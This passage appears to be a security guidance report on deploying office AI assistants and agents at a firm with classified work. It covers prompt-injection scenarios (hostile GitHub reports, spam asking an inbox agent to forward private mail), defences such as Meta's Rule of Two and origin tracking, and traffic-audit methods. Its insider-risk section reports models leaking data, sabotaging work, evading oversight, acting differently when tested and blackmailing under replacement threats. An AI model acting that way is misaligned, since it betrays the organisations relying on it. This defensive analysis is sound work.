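Connectors link the assistant to outside services such as a customer database or a code library. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets users combine tools from different makers. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that suppliers usually fix unsafe combinations inside their own products, but cannot protect a user who combines separate tools unsafely. Even a single connector can create an unsafe combination. For example, a connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code, could let the assistant read problem reports that anyone may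 file, open private code and publish changes. An attacker could then file a report telling the assistant to publish the private code.

The firm should therefore block all connectors by default and approve them one at a time. Each request should list what the connector can read, who can write to the places it reads, and what it can send or change. The administrator then has to compare these details with those of the connectors the same employees already have, because two connectors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

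### Approval before consequential actions

An assistant that acts for an employee normally uses the employee's permissions, but permission to send email does not mean that the employee wanted a particular email sent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. In principle, asking a person to approve each action solves this problem.

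Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated, according to *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026). The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are legitimate. The declining attention matters more, because a hostile request may come after 50 harmless ones.

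The firm should require an employee's approval only for actions that reach someone outside the firm or are hard to reverse, such as sending external mail, making payments, deleting or sharing files, and changing permissions. Saving a draft needs no approval. Ordinary software, rather than the assistant, should generate the approval request and show the actual recipient, amount and attachment, because a hijacked assistant could describe a transfer to a fraudster as a routine refund. A second employee should also approve large payments, as many firms already require when no AI is involved.

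### Keeping three abilities apart

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, outsiders' text and a way to send information out. He advised users to avoid this combination entirely. He distrusts products that promise to detect hostile text because, he says, catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

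- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, or another reliable check must be in place. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, which makes Meta's rule more useful to industrial sites.

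In Meta's example, an attacker sends a spam email instructing an agent that manages an inbox to collect private messages and forward them. The designer can let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, give it no private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two options are hardly practical for an ordinary office assistant, because a mailbox is private and anybody can write to it, so the firm has to control what the assistant sends.

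The firm could apply the rule to four common jobs like this:

| Job | Untrusted text | Private data | Sending or changing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the inbox | Yes | Yes | Restricted | Drafts only; no outside pictures, links or web search |
| Researching competitors online | Yes | No | Yes | A separate session with no work files or mail |
| Sending monthly staffing figures | No | Yes | Yes | Reads only a folder that the personnel team controls |
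| Paying invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | A person approves every payment |

The second row shows why Meta applies the rule to sessions. An employee may do all four jobs in a day, as long as text from the web is no longer in the conversation when the assistant opens the personnel folder. As on an isolated network, this requires the assistant's memory to be off or separate for each job.

Agents that each follow the rule can still break it as a team. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives the example of one agent that reads untrusted email and another that reads private records, both of which pass text to a third agent that can make payments. The third agent is then exposed to hostile text and private data at once. The paper's check traces every path that text can take and flags any agent that can act and can receive both kinds of text. The corrected team passes on only fixed fields from an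 incoming message, such as an amount and an invoice number, so no model reads the sender's own sentences.

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in a summary. An inbox assistant that cannot send anything may still falsely tell the purchasing officer that a supplier has changed its bank account. The payment check has to catch this, for example through a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file.

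### What tracking the origin of data costs

The design rule is crude, because it treats every outgoing message as dangerous once a session has touched both private data and outside text. A more precise method records the origin of each piece of data and checks it before every action. CaMeL combines this tracking with its separate planning model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that the planning model stops an attacker from choosing the actions, while tracking origin stops the attacker from supplying the contents of an action, such as the address for an email that the user did ask for.

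Each piece of data carries a mark for whether its source is trusted and a list of people allowed to read it. When an assistant combines two sources, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a price list, and Ben, Carla and David may read a contract, a summary of both may go to Ben and Carla:

{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

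Kim and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Microsoft, built FLOWSH, a version of the command line through which agents run programs. FLOWSH records which files each command reads, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and inspects every network request before it leaves. If an action breaks a rule, FLOWSH asks a person what to do.

The researchers gave an agent 17 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, three times each. They also built 19 attacks and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the hostile text. Without protection, every attack succeeded. With FLOWSH, none of 40 attempts succeeded, even with nobody available to approve or refuse. Forty attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate of up to about 7%, so the better reason for confidence is that fixed rules make the decision instead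 of a model's judgement.

| Data the task needed | Completed, with an approver | Completed, with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted sources, nothing confidential | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted sources and confidential data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Overall, the agent completed 88.2% of runs when a person was available to approve its actions and 58.8% when nobody was. An agent restricted only by the need for a person's approval completed 96.1%. The entire drop came from tasks that mix outside text with private data, as much office work does. An agent working overnight with nobody to ask would fail most of these tasks.

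FLOWSH made approval more manageable, with 1.2 requests per completed task compared with 6.7 for the unrestricted agent. An employee who delegates ten tasks a day would see about 12 requests instead of 67. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first request the approver saw was the attack itself. However, the approver in these tests refused every hostile action, so the 88.2% is a best case for real staff.

Other recent work suggests that protection does not always reduce usefulness. In *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), the software explains each refusal to the agent and points it to safe data. In one test, a user wants to reorder a shirt and a message tells the agent to order a different product. The software blocks the order because the product did not come from the user's order history, and sends the agent back to that history. Across four sets of tests, the attack success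 rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, while the share of completed tasks rose by up to 12.7%. The rules were task-specific and checked by hand, so a firm would have to write its own, and a 14% attack success rate is too high for an agent that can pay invoices. *APPA* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64.2% to 91% of the usefulness measure achieved.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have mostly tested such defences against fixed lists of attacks, a method that made earlier defences look much stronger than they were. They designed an attack to get round Progent, a system that limits which actions an agent may take, and it did no better than ordinary attacks (a 2.6% success rate, compared with 4.2%). This is encouraging but thin evidence, because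 they tested only one small model and one style of attack.

They also identify a weakness that no rule can fix. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a question, the software treats the text as the employee's own and trusts it. Origin tracking fails when text is marked wrongly at the source, just as data loss prevention fails when labels are missing. The firm cannot yet use FLOWSH or Environment Steering in Copilot because both are research prototypes, but it can ask agent vendors whether their products track the origin of text and how they handle pasted text.

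### Letting AI assign the labels

Since so much depends on labels, an organisation with millions of unmarked pages will want software to apply them. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to begin a small pilot of this approach with classified information within six months, using the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, Lawrence reported, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which until now only designated officials could make.

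The case for automation is strong. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one page a minute, one person would need about 2.3 million hours, or roughly 1,270 working years, to review that backlog. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help with mislabelled information and get allies what they need sooner. He also warned that information could be misclassified faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from releases that are harmless on their own.

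The plan is circular, because labels restrain AI systems that nobody fully trusts to judge what is sensitive, and here an AI system would make that judgement. If its error rate were 1%, a run through the backlog would mislabel 1.4 million pages. An adversary might also try to plant text in a document to make the classifier mark a page too low. And if human officials later check their decisions against ACME's reference, they may lose the independent standard that would show the reference was wrong.

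A site can reduce this circularity by letting software raise a file's label but requiring a person to approve lowering it. Most mistakes will then over-protect files, which is irritating but reversible. The illustrative firm could try this first on its 12,000 purchasing files, have two people label a random 300 by hand without seeing the software's labels, and compare the results. But if the assistant refuses half their questions, staff will go back to personal accounts.

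### NIST's unfinished control overlays

No official US standard yet specifies which of these controls are enough. NIST has been working on overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and AI developers' own security. NIST renamed the project on October 20, 2026, to comply with an executive order requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Older documents use the previous name, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, so a thorough search should include both.

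NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released only *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning software that forecasts or sorts, such as a program that predicts machine failures. When the project changed its name, a new fiscal year had begun and NIST still listed no full draft. It had not yet outlined the overlays for assistants and agents, which an office network needs most.

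NIST has not finished the overlays, so a supplier cannot yet truthfully advertise compliance with them. The firm can instead ask which existing SP 800-53 controls the supplier applies to the assistant, and keep a dated record of its own permissions review, label tests and approved connectors. Much of that record should still apply once the overlays are finished.

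## Auditing an assistant's data flows

The illustrative firm has restricted Copilot's permissions, labels and connectors, but nearly everything it knows about where Copilot sends data comes from Microsoft. A data-flow audit can check that information. Testers can determine fairly well what an assistant sends and where, but only partly how long the recipient keeps it.

### How to run an audit

1. Write down a claim that a test could prove false. "Copilot is secure" is too vague. "When someone in the bids team asks Copilot about an open document, its text goes only to the Microsoft services named in our contract" is specific enough.
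2. Plant documents containing markers, which are random strings that appear nowhere else. With 12 characters drawn from a set of 32, there are about 10^18 possible markers, so a chance match is practically impossible. Use different markers in the filename, the body, a comment, a picture and a second open window, so that each match shows what the assistant collected. Add an invented fact, such as a valve pressure, because a summary may drop the marker and keep the fact.
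3. Run a fixed list of tasks on a test machine with the same settings as staff laptops and a new account. Record the idle machine first, for comparison. Douglas Leith of Trinity College Dublin found in 2021 that even idle iPhones and Android phones contacted Apple or Google every four and a half minutes on average.
4. Record all network traffic, and compare the machine's files before and after each task. Search both for the markers, including in compressed or encoded form.
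5. Compare every destination with the supplier's list of the companies that process data for it, and ask the supplier to explain any that do not match.
6. Ask the supplier for the records it holds on the test account. The firm knows exactly what it sent, so if it asked 50 questions and the export contains 46, the export is incomplete and cannot support a promise of deletion.
7. Repeat the tasks after each update and compare the destinations with the earlier list.

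Each task also needs repeated runs within a round, because assistants do not behave the same way every time. If an assistant uploads a document in one run out of 20, a tester who does 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing it (0.95^20). It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. For 30 tasks, that is 1,770 runs, or about 59 hours at two minutes each, which a script can do over a long weekend.

Much of the recorded traffic is in undocumented formats, so somebody has to write a decoder. *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) concludes that a language model is unreliable at analyzing such data but useful for making the tools to analyze it. A tester who uses an AI-written decoder should check it against a request whose contents are already known.

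### What testers cannot see

Almost all of an assistant's traffic is encrypted, so testers usually read it through an interception proxy, a program that sits between the test machine and the internet. The tester installs the proxy's certificate on the machine, which then treats the proxy as the real server and lets it decrypt the traffic. Test accounts are essential because a proxy on an employee's laptop would also reveal private messages and passwords.

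Some apps bypass the proxy by using QUIC, a newer protocol for connecting to servers. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a setup that blocks UDP port 443, which QUIC uses, and records every packet separately from the proxy. Without this recording, a tester could mistake traffic that bypassed the proxy for no traffic.

Certificate pinning is harder to get around. An app with pinning accepts only a particular certificate or key, so it rejects the proxy's. A tester can switch off the check by altering the app while it runs. This is feasible on a Mac, but on an iPhone it normally requires breaking Apple's protections, which may be impossible on a current version of iOS. If the check stays on, the tester learns only the destination, time and size of each transfer, and should record the contents as unknown in the inventory. Pinning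 also protects users from real eavesdroppers, so a firm should not expect suppliers to abandon it, but a large customer could ask for a test version without it.

Nobody outside the supplier can see what happens to the data after it reaches the supplier's servers. The supplier may pass a question to another company's model, keep a copy or show it to a reviewer, and the laptop's traffic would look the same in each case. Step 6 is the only part of the audit that covers this stage, and it depends on the supplier's honesty and record-keeping. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, warned in December 2024 that people who asked Microsoft for their Copilot data got incomplete and hard-to-understand replies.

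Suppliers can also turn on a feature from their own servers without installing anything on the laptop, and often do so for some customers first. Two laptops with the same version number may therefore behave differently, and an audit describes only the test machine on the day of the test. Besides repeating the tasks after updates, the firm should run a shorter set of them every month and set its network monitoring to report any destination the assistant has not contacted before.

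Agents choose their own steps, which makes it harder to work out which action caused which transfer. *ANT* (2026), a collection of recorded agent traffic, ran each task in its own virtual network and put the agent's actions and the packets on a single timeline. It used simulated services for tasks that changed something. A firm testing an agent that sends mail should likewise give it a dummy mail server.

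*AudAgent* (2025) presents a tool that checks whether an agent follows its privacy policy while it works, by reading the traffic between the agent's software on the user's computer, the model and any outside tools. The tool suits a coding agent that runs on a laptop, but it would reveal much less about Copilot Autopilot, which runs in Microsoft's cloud.

### What a test of Siri found

*AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), a study for Lumia Security, which sells AI traffic monitoring, intercepted traffic from Siri and Apple Intelligence on a Mac. "Hello" and a question about the time produced no traffic, but a question about the weather did. Magid could read the traffic to Siri's search service, but certificate pinning protected the traffic to its dictation server. To read that traffic, Magid used a tool called Frida to turn off the certificate check inside Siri's process.

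| Request | What left the Mac | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or web search | Location, installed apps related to the question, open apps, details of audio that was playing | Siri's search and dictation servers |
| Sending a message | The message, the recipient's phone number, open apps, details of audio | Siri's dictation server |
| Rewriting text with Writing Tools | The relevant text | Private Cloud Compute |
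| Creating a picture with Image Playground | Nothing | – |
| Asking ChatGPT through Siri | The question | Apple's relay to ChatGPT, with a copy to Siri's search service |

For a sensitive workplace, the incidental data is at least as worrying as the messages. The audio details included the title of a confidential document in Notion, a note-taking app. The list of weather apps included one inside a Windows virtual machine on the Mac. An engineer who asks about the weather could reveal a project's name or the specialised software a laboratory uses.

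Magid reported the findings in February 2025, and in March Apple acknowledged the issue and said it would work towards a fix. But in July Apple attributed the problem to other companies' use of SiriKit, which connects their apps to Siri. A spokesperson said that Apple "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to Siri's privacy policies, according to CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling* (2025).

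Apple is right about location, since *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that the device's location goes to the company with requests if the user has turned on Location Services for Siri. The SiriKit explanation is weaker, because Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test app built from Apple's instructions. Messages still went through normally when Magid blocked Siri's servers, so Apple did not need the text to deliver them.

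The dispute is about whether Apple had told users enough. Apple did not deny that the data leaves, which is what a site needs to know. The study's practical advice is to block the dictation server at the firewall, which did not impair Siri in Magid's tests. Blocking the search service as well does impair Siri. Neither block affects a phone that uses a mobile network. The tests predate Siri AI by more than a year, so the firm would have to repeat them before relying on the results for today's iPhones.

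### What a test of browser assistants found

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular assistants that users add to the Chrome browser. Because these are not operating-system-level assistants, the findings do not carry over to Copilot or Siri, but the method does. The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites, a total of 200 runs, and began each run with a fresh browser profile and, where possible, a new account. Ten of the sites were private, such as a health portal, an email account and a bank, and the researchers logged in to these with their own accounts. On each site, they asked the assistant for a summary and then asked a question about something on the page.

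Nine of the ten assistants sent users' questions to their own servers, which passed them to a model. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's website, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. The researchers saw another, Harpa, collect health records, academic records and private messages, although its store page stated "we do not collect or sell userdata". Harpa also kept the entire chat history in a browser database that remains after the browser is closed. A tester who recorded only network traffic could have missed this stored history.

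Perplexity's assistant instead sent the page's address, and Perplexity's server fetched the page. The server could not log in as the user, so it could not reach private pages. A buyer could reasonably prefer this design, because the protection does not depend on the supplier recognising sensitive material.

The researchers also gave each assistant invented personal details and later asked it about the user. In the control runs, where they had given none, two assistants still answered yes when asked whether the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports. An assistant's answers are therefore poor evidence of what it has retained unless there is a comparison. If the firm asks Copilot about the invented valve pressure, it should ask the same question from an account that never had access to the document.

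Vekaria and colleagues covered nine assistants in the version published at the USENIX Security conference and reported the same main findings. They acknowledged in the earlier version that their method could not detect whether a supplier keeps account data on its servers after a user deletes it.

### What outsiders can verify in Apple's cloud

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that audits depend less on the supplier's word. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) lists outside verification among Apple's three core claims about privacy.

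Apple publishes the programs that run on its servers as binaries, which are compiled code that is hard for people to read. Researchers can search them for code that stores or forwards requests. Apple devices send requests only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they run approved software, so Apple could not secretly install a different version without defeating the proof. Apple also promised researchers access to working servers in a special research mode. For the part of the service that runs on Google Cloud, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware and requires proof from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak data.

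These arrangements are much stronger than a contract, because a customer may have no way to detect a breach of contract. Publishing the software helps outsiders detect a harmful change but does not prevent one. Apple decides which software to approve, and somebody has to examine each version carefully enough to notice a problem. Users also have to trust the chip makers, and trust that nobody has found a flaw and kept it secret.

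Private Cloud Compute also protects only the requests that reach it. The messages in Magid's study went to Siri's ordinary servers, and Magid notes that users cannot tell which route a request will take. "Hey Siri, what is the weather today?" took a different route, under a different privacy policy, from the same question addressed to ChatGPT. A traffic test can establish the route, but the tester has to know that some addresses for Private Cloud Compute belong to Cloudflare and Fastly, which relay the requests. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the relays, which are a privacy feature, for a leak to a third party.

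Less is certain about the Google Cloud part. According to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, outsiders would largely have to take Apple's word for its security until the company opened it to inspection. Apple said in June 2026 that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer and that details of the research programme would follow later in the year. Before relying on it, a laboratory should check that the full protections are in place, that Apple has published the programme details, and that independent researchers have used the access.

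### Why the amount of traffic reveals little

A site that cannot decrypt an assistant's traffic may hope to notice a leak from its size. Suppose an engineer's assistant exchanges 50 megabytes with its servers on an ordinary day, and one day it also sends out a confidential 40-page report. At about 3,000 characters a page, the report is 120,000 characters, or about 120 kilobytes of plain text:

120 kB ÷ 50,000 kB = 0.24%

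If the daily total normally varies by 10%, or 5 megabytes, an alarm set at 10% above normal would let 41 reports of this size through in a day. Compression could shrink the text to a third of its size, and a password or a short process recipe would be far smaller. The login details that a coding agent reportedly sent out from the Pentagon's NIPRNet would barely have changed the daily total.

Counting only uploads helps a little. If 5 of the 50 megabytes are uploads, the report makes up 2.4% of them, which is still easy to miss. Volume alarms are useful for detecting bulk theft, such as an agent copying a whole project folder, and the theft of scanned pages, which are much larger than text. To detect the theft of a single document, the firm has to check where the data goes and, if it can decrypt the traffic, what the data contains.

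### Reviewing an assistant on paper

Many public bodies have assessed assistants without running their own traffic tests. In January 2025 the city of Gothenburg in Sweden temporarily closed Copilot Chat and began a review. The city told staff that users might enter sensitive information, which Microsoft's cloud would then process. Staff could reach the chat through Microsoft 365 on the web and through the Edge browser. The review relied on contracts, a risk analysis and meetings with Microsoft.

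That approach suited much of the city's problem. Gothenburg already knew that the information went to Microsoft under Microsoft's data protection agreement. It still had to decide whether the terms were good enough and what staff should be allowed to enter, and recording network traffic could not settle either question. Contracts also cover retention and reuse on the server, which traffic tests are least able to check. But the documents and meetings could not show whether the two routes to Copilot behaved alike, or whether any data went to an undeclared destination. A few days of testing with planted documents would have complemented the review well.

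Paper reviews can lead organisations to stop or reconsider using an assistant. Amsterdam stopped a Copilot pilot after SLM Rijk, the office that manages the Dutch government's large software suppliers, concluded in a privacy assessment that public bodies could not yet use Copilot without breaking the rules. VNG's *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025) advised other Dutch municipalities to decide deliberately whether the risks outweighed the benefits.

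Such reviews also go out of date quickly. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a Danish government agency's data-protection assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, is 245 pages long. The agency finished the first version on December 1, 2025 and updated it 12 weeks later. A small firm cannot keep up that pace, but it can reuse the legal analysis from such an assessment and spend its time testing its own settings.

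*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) shows how much a reviewer can learn from documents alone. Chung and Badhe, both Google employees, developed a method for assessing assistants built into operating systems and applied it to Apple's on-device models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Gemini Nano and Microsoft's Recall, using the companies' public documentation. They scored each system on five dimensions and graded the strength of the evidence separately. They could not score one dimension for any of the four systems, because the documentation did not establish how each system controls a task that passes through several apps. When they compared two sets of assessments, they also found ambiguities over what users are told, how long data is kept and who is accountable. A firm can grade evidence separately in its own inventory to distinguish what a supplier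 has documented from what the firm has tested.

### When an audit justifies lifting a ban

If an audit finds even one marker at an undeclared destination, the claim that the assistant sends data only to declared destinations is false. A hundred clean runs make the claim more likely to be true but don't prove it. Whether that evidence is enough depends on why the site imposed the ban.

| Reason for the ban | Whether an audit can remove it |
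|---|---|
| Nobody knew where the data went | Yes, if repeated tests find only declared destinations |
| The supplier might keep or reuse the data | Partly; the site also needs contract terms and, ideally, a design that outsiders can verify |
| Staff might enter information the supplier may not hold | No; this needs separate accounts, labels and training |
| An outsider might hijack the assistant | No; ordinary tasks do not reproduce an attack |
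| The information is classified | No; the system needs government authorisation |
| A device might record speech in a secure room | No; the device stays outside |

The European Parliament's uncertainty about its tablets belongs in the first row. The hijacking row is the easiest to overlook. An audit of normal use would not have revealed EchoLeak, because no data leaked until a hostile email arrived. The firm can add attack emails to its list of tasks, but known attacks mainly test for flaws that the supplier has already fixed.

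After an audit, the illustrative firm could reasonably end a ban on its 400 office staff using Copilot for ordinary correspondence and reports. It would need clean results on every task, an explanation for each destination, contract terms that cover retention, and a way to switch the assistant off quickly. The approval should name the features, settings and account types the firm tested, so that it does not automatically extend to Cowork or Autopilot. It should also lapse after six months, or as soon as monitoring finds a new destination that the supplier cannot explain, unless somebody has repeated the tests.

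## Extending an insider-risk programme to AI agents

An audit describes only how an assistant behaved on a test machine, so once a site approves an agent, somebody has to watch what it does every day. Sites that hold classified information already employ people to watch for harm by staff, and the illustrative firm must decide which parts of that work can also cover agents.

### What US rules require for people

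President Barack Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programmes in 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leaks. The *National Insider Threat Policy* and its minimum standards followed in 2012. Each agency must name a senior official to run its programme and give the programme's staff access to security, personnel and network records. It must also monitor what users do on classified networks. Employees with a clearance take awareness training within 30 days of starting and every year after. They also sign an agreement accepting that the government may use their network activity against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

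*§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, extends these duties to private contractors with classified work. A contractor must appoint a senior official for insider threats and inspect its programme at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify the inspection in writing. DCSA's *Insider Threat* page traces the contractor rules to the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013, in which a contractor killed 12 people. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* page, nuclear companies with clearances have similar duties, including monitoring user activity on any classified system.

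The illustrative firm must already have an insider-risk programme because 60 of its staff do classified work. Its agents would run on the office network, so extending the programme to them would be voluntary.

### Which measures work on an agent

Vetting relies on a person's history, such as foreign travel and contacts, finances and sometimes polygraph results. An AI agent has no such history, so the nearest substitute is testing. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, recommend testing a model under hostile conditions in the setting where it will work. They wrote the memo for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Testers can put an agent through thousands of tempting situations, which no employer could do to an employee. But some models behave differently when they detect a test,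 and the results no longer apply once the supplier changes the model.

Training, warning banners and signed agreements work partly by deterrence. A person who knows the employer records every download may decide not to steal for fear of dismissal or prison, which do not threaten an agent. A warning about monitoring might still change a model's behaviour, but a site cannot rely on it.

Programmes for people also look for signs of personal trouble, such as debt, a grievance or unusual working hours, so that a manager can step in early. These signs don't apply to an agent, which has no private life and may work at three in the morning because somebody scheduled it to. More useful signs are access to files the task does not require, contact with a new destination, a request for wider permissions, or a report of its work that does not match the logs.

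Motive is harder to apply to AI agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk of agents to their autonomy rather than human intent, which suggests that investigators would waste their time looking for a motive. Anthropic, however, linked the harmful behaviour in its blackmail experiments to a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. An investigator should therefore read the agent's instructions and look for conflicting goals, which the firm can correct.

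Access limits work better on agents than on people. An accountant who needs a payroll folder for one hour a month usually keeps access all year, because asking each time is a nuisance. An agent can request access each time it needs the folder, and the system can withdraw it after the hour. The agent then has access for 12 hours a year instead of 8,760.

Separation of duties, which prevents any one person from completing a sensitive action alone, can also be applied to AI agents. However, two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. If two employees each wrongly approve a convincing fake invoice 5% of the time and judge independently, both will approve it 0.25% of the time. Two copies of a model with the same error rate could both approve it nearly 5% of the time. The second approver should therefore be a person or, for minor actions, a different company's model that checks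 different evidence.

AI agents can keep running after the employees who set them up have left. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a classification of risks from machine accounts, calls agents "orphaned" if they stay active after they are no longer needed. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 staff leave each year and each has set up two agents, the firm gains 200 agents a year with nobody responsible for them. An employee dismissed after a dispute might also have left an agent running on a credential that still works. The leaving checklist therefore needs an extra line, to transfer each of the person's agents to a named colleague or shut it down. The firm can revoke an agent's credentials in seconds. It can also delete the agent's stored memory, which it cannot do with a departing employee's memory, though the supplier may keep copies.

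### Whether an agent counts as an insider

On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed treating advanced AI models as insider risks in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, though he does not claim that models are malicious. He notes that companies have decades of practice in managing such actors by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing the damage they could do.

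Pistillo and colleagues make a more formal case. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. AI models in government now have authorised access, and in experiments some models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to evade oversight. Most official definitions still apply only to people. The national policy, for example, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to government resources. The memo calls the omission of AI a coverage gap.

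One argument against extending an insider-risk programme to AI agents is that they are software, which organisations already manage through identity and access management, the systems that decide which accounts exist and what each may do. The people who run insider programmes are often specialists in personnel, security and counterintelligence, with no particular skill in configuring software. Programme powers such as interviews, disciplinary action and referral to the police also make no sense for an agent.

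Calling an agent an insider can also hide who is responsible. If a firm's incident report concludes that "the insider" was a coding agent, readers may overlook the contractor who gave it a login and the manager who failed to check. Unlike an employee, an agent cannot share the blame. Nadella writes that a model provider's assurances do not relieve customers of responsibility for what a model does. This is sound advice, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI. A site that accepts it should still hold its supplier responsible for product defects, such as ReLeak and the confidential-email fault.

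Pistillo and colleagues also go too far in calling the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. A site can copy an agent, suspend it without legal process and replay its task with different instructions, none of which it can do with an employee. Thousands of agents may also share one model and therefore the same flaw, whereas employees' weaknesses differ. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in adversarial tests will not necessarily misbehave in use. Agents on government systems are also under some control even when no insider programme covers them, because those systems already need security authorisation.

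The two sides recommend much the same controls. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, an idea he traces to a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions. In practice, the two sides differ in their starting assumption. People who manage insider risk assume that someone they trust may betray them, while managers of ordinary software usually assume that an approved program will keep doing its job. The insider-risk assumption suits an agent that reads outsiders' email, because a single message can make the agent act against the organisation it works for.

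The illustrative firm can adopt the assumption without settling whether an agent is itself an insider. Its IT security staff would be responsible for the agents' accounts, permissions and logs. The insider-risk team would receive the alerts and investigate the people involved, such as an employee who uses an agent to collect files. The federal rule already requires contractors to gather relevant information that points to an insider threat, and that information would include an agent's records when a cleared employee was directing it.

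Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes January 2026 guidance that combines physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness in one programme. At a firm that uses AI agents, the team should include someone who can read their logs.

### The five governments' advice on agents

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from five governments. NSA (2026), a co-author, announced it on April 30. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

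| Category | The agencies' example | What the firm would check |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent can reach finance, email and contracts, so an attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can approve payments | Whether each permission is still necessary |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up, and an attacker exploits the outdated approval | Whether the system checks every request |
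| Behaviour | An agent with orders to maximise uptime disables security updates | Conflicting goals, and results in test runs |
| Structure | Connected agents accept each other's invented results and choose a malicious tool | What each agent may pass to the next |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one erred | Whether the logs identify each agent |

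Most of these failures would be familiar to anyone who has managed ordinary software, which supports the agencies' view that AI security belongs within existing cyber security rather than in a separate discipline. A firm that follows this advice can use the access reviews, monitoring and incident procedures it already has. The behaviour category fits this approach least well, because ordinary software does not look for unexpected ways to reach a goal. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

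The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this advice excludes most of what the firm would want an agent to do. An office mailbox contains bids and personnel matters, and paying invoices is not low-risk. The firm could still use an agent for tasks such as researching public information, booking rooms and tidying the format of reports. It can start with these and widen the agent's permissions in stages, which the agencies also recommend. They add that it is better to eliminate some repetitive work than to automate it.

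The US military has gone much further. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents built on GenAI.mil may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data, and that the military reportedly uses AI to identify and rank targets in live operations. Citing press accounts, they also report that the NSA, which co-wrote the advice, uses limited-release models to scan for exploitable security flaws. Some of the models now on classified networks only answer questions and are not agents, but an agent that handles controlled information is hard to reconcile with the words "non-sensitive tasks".

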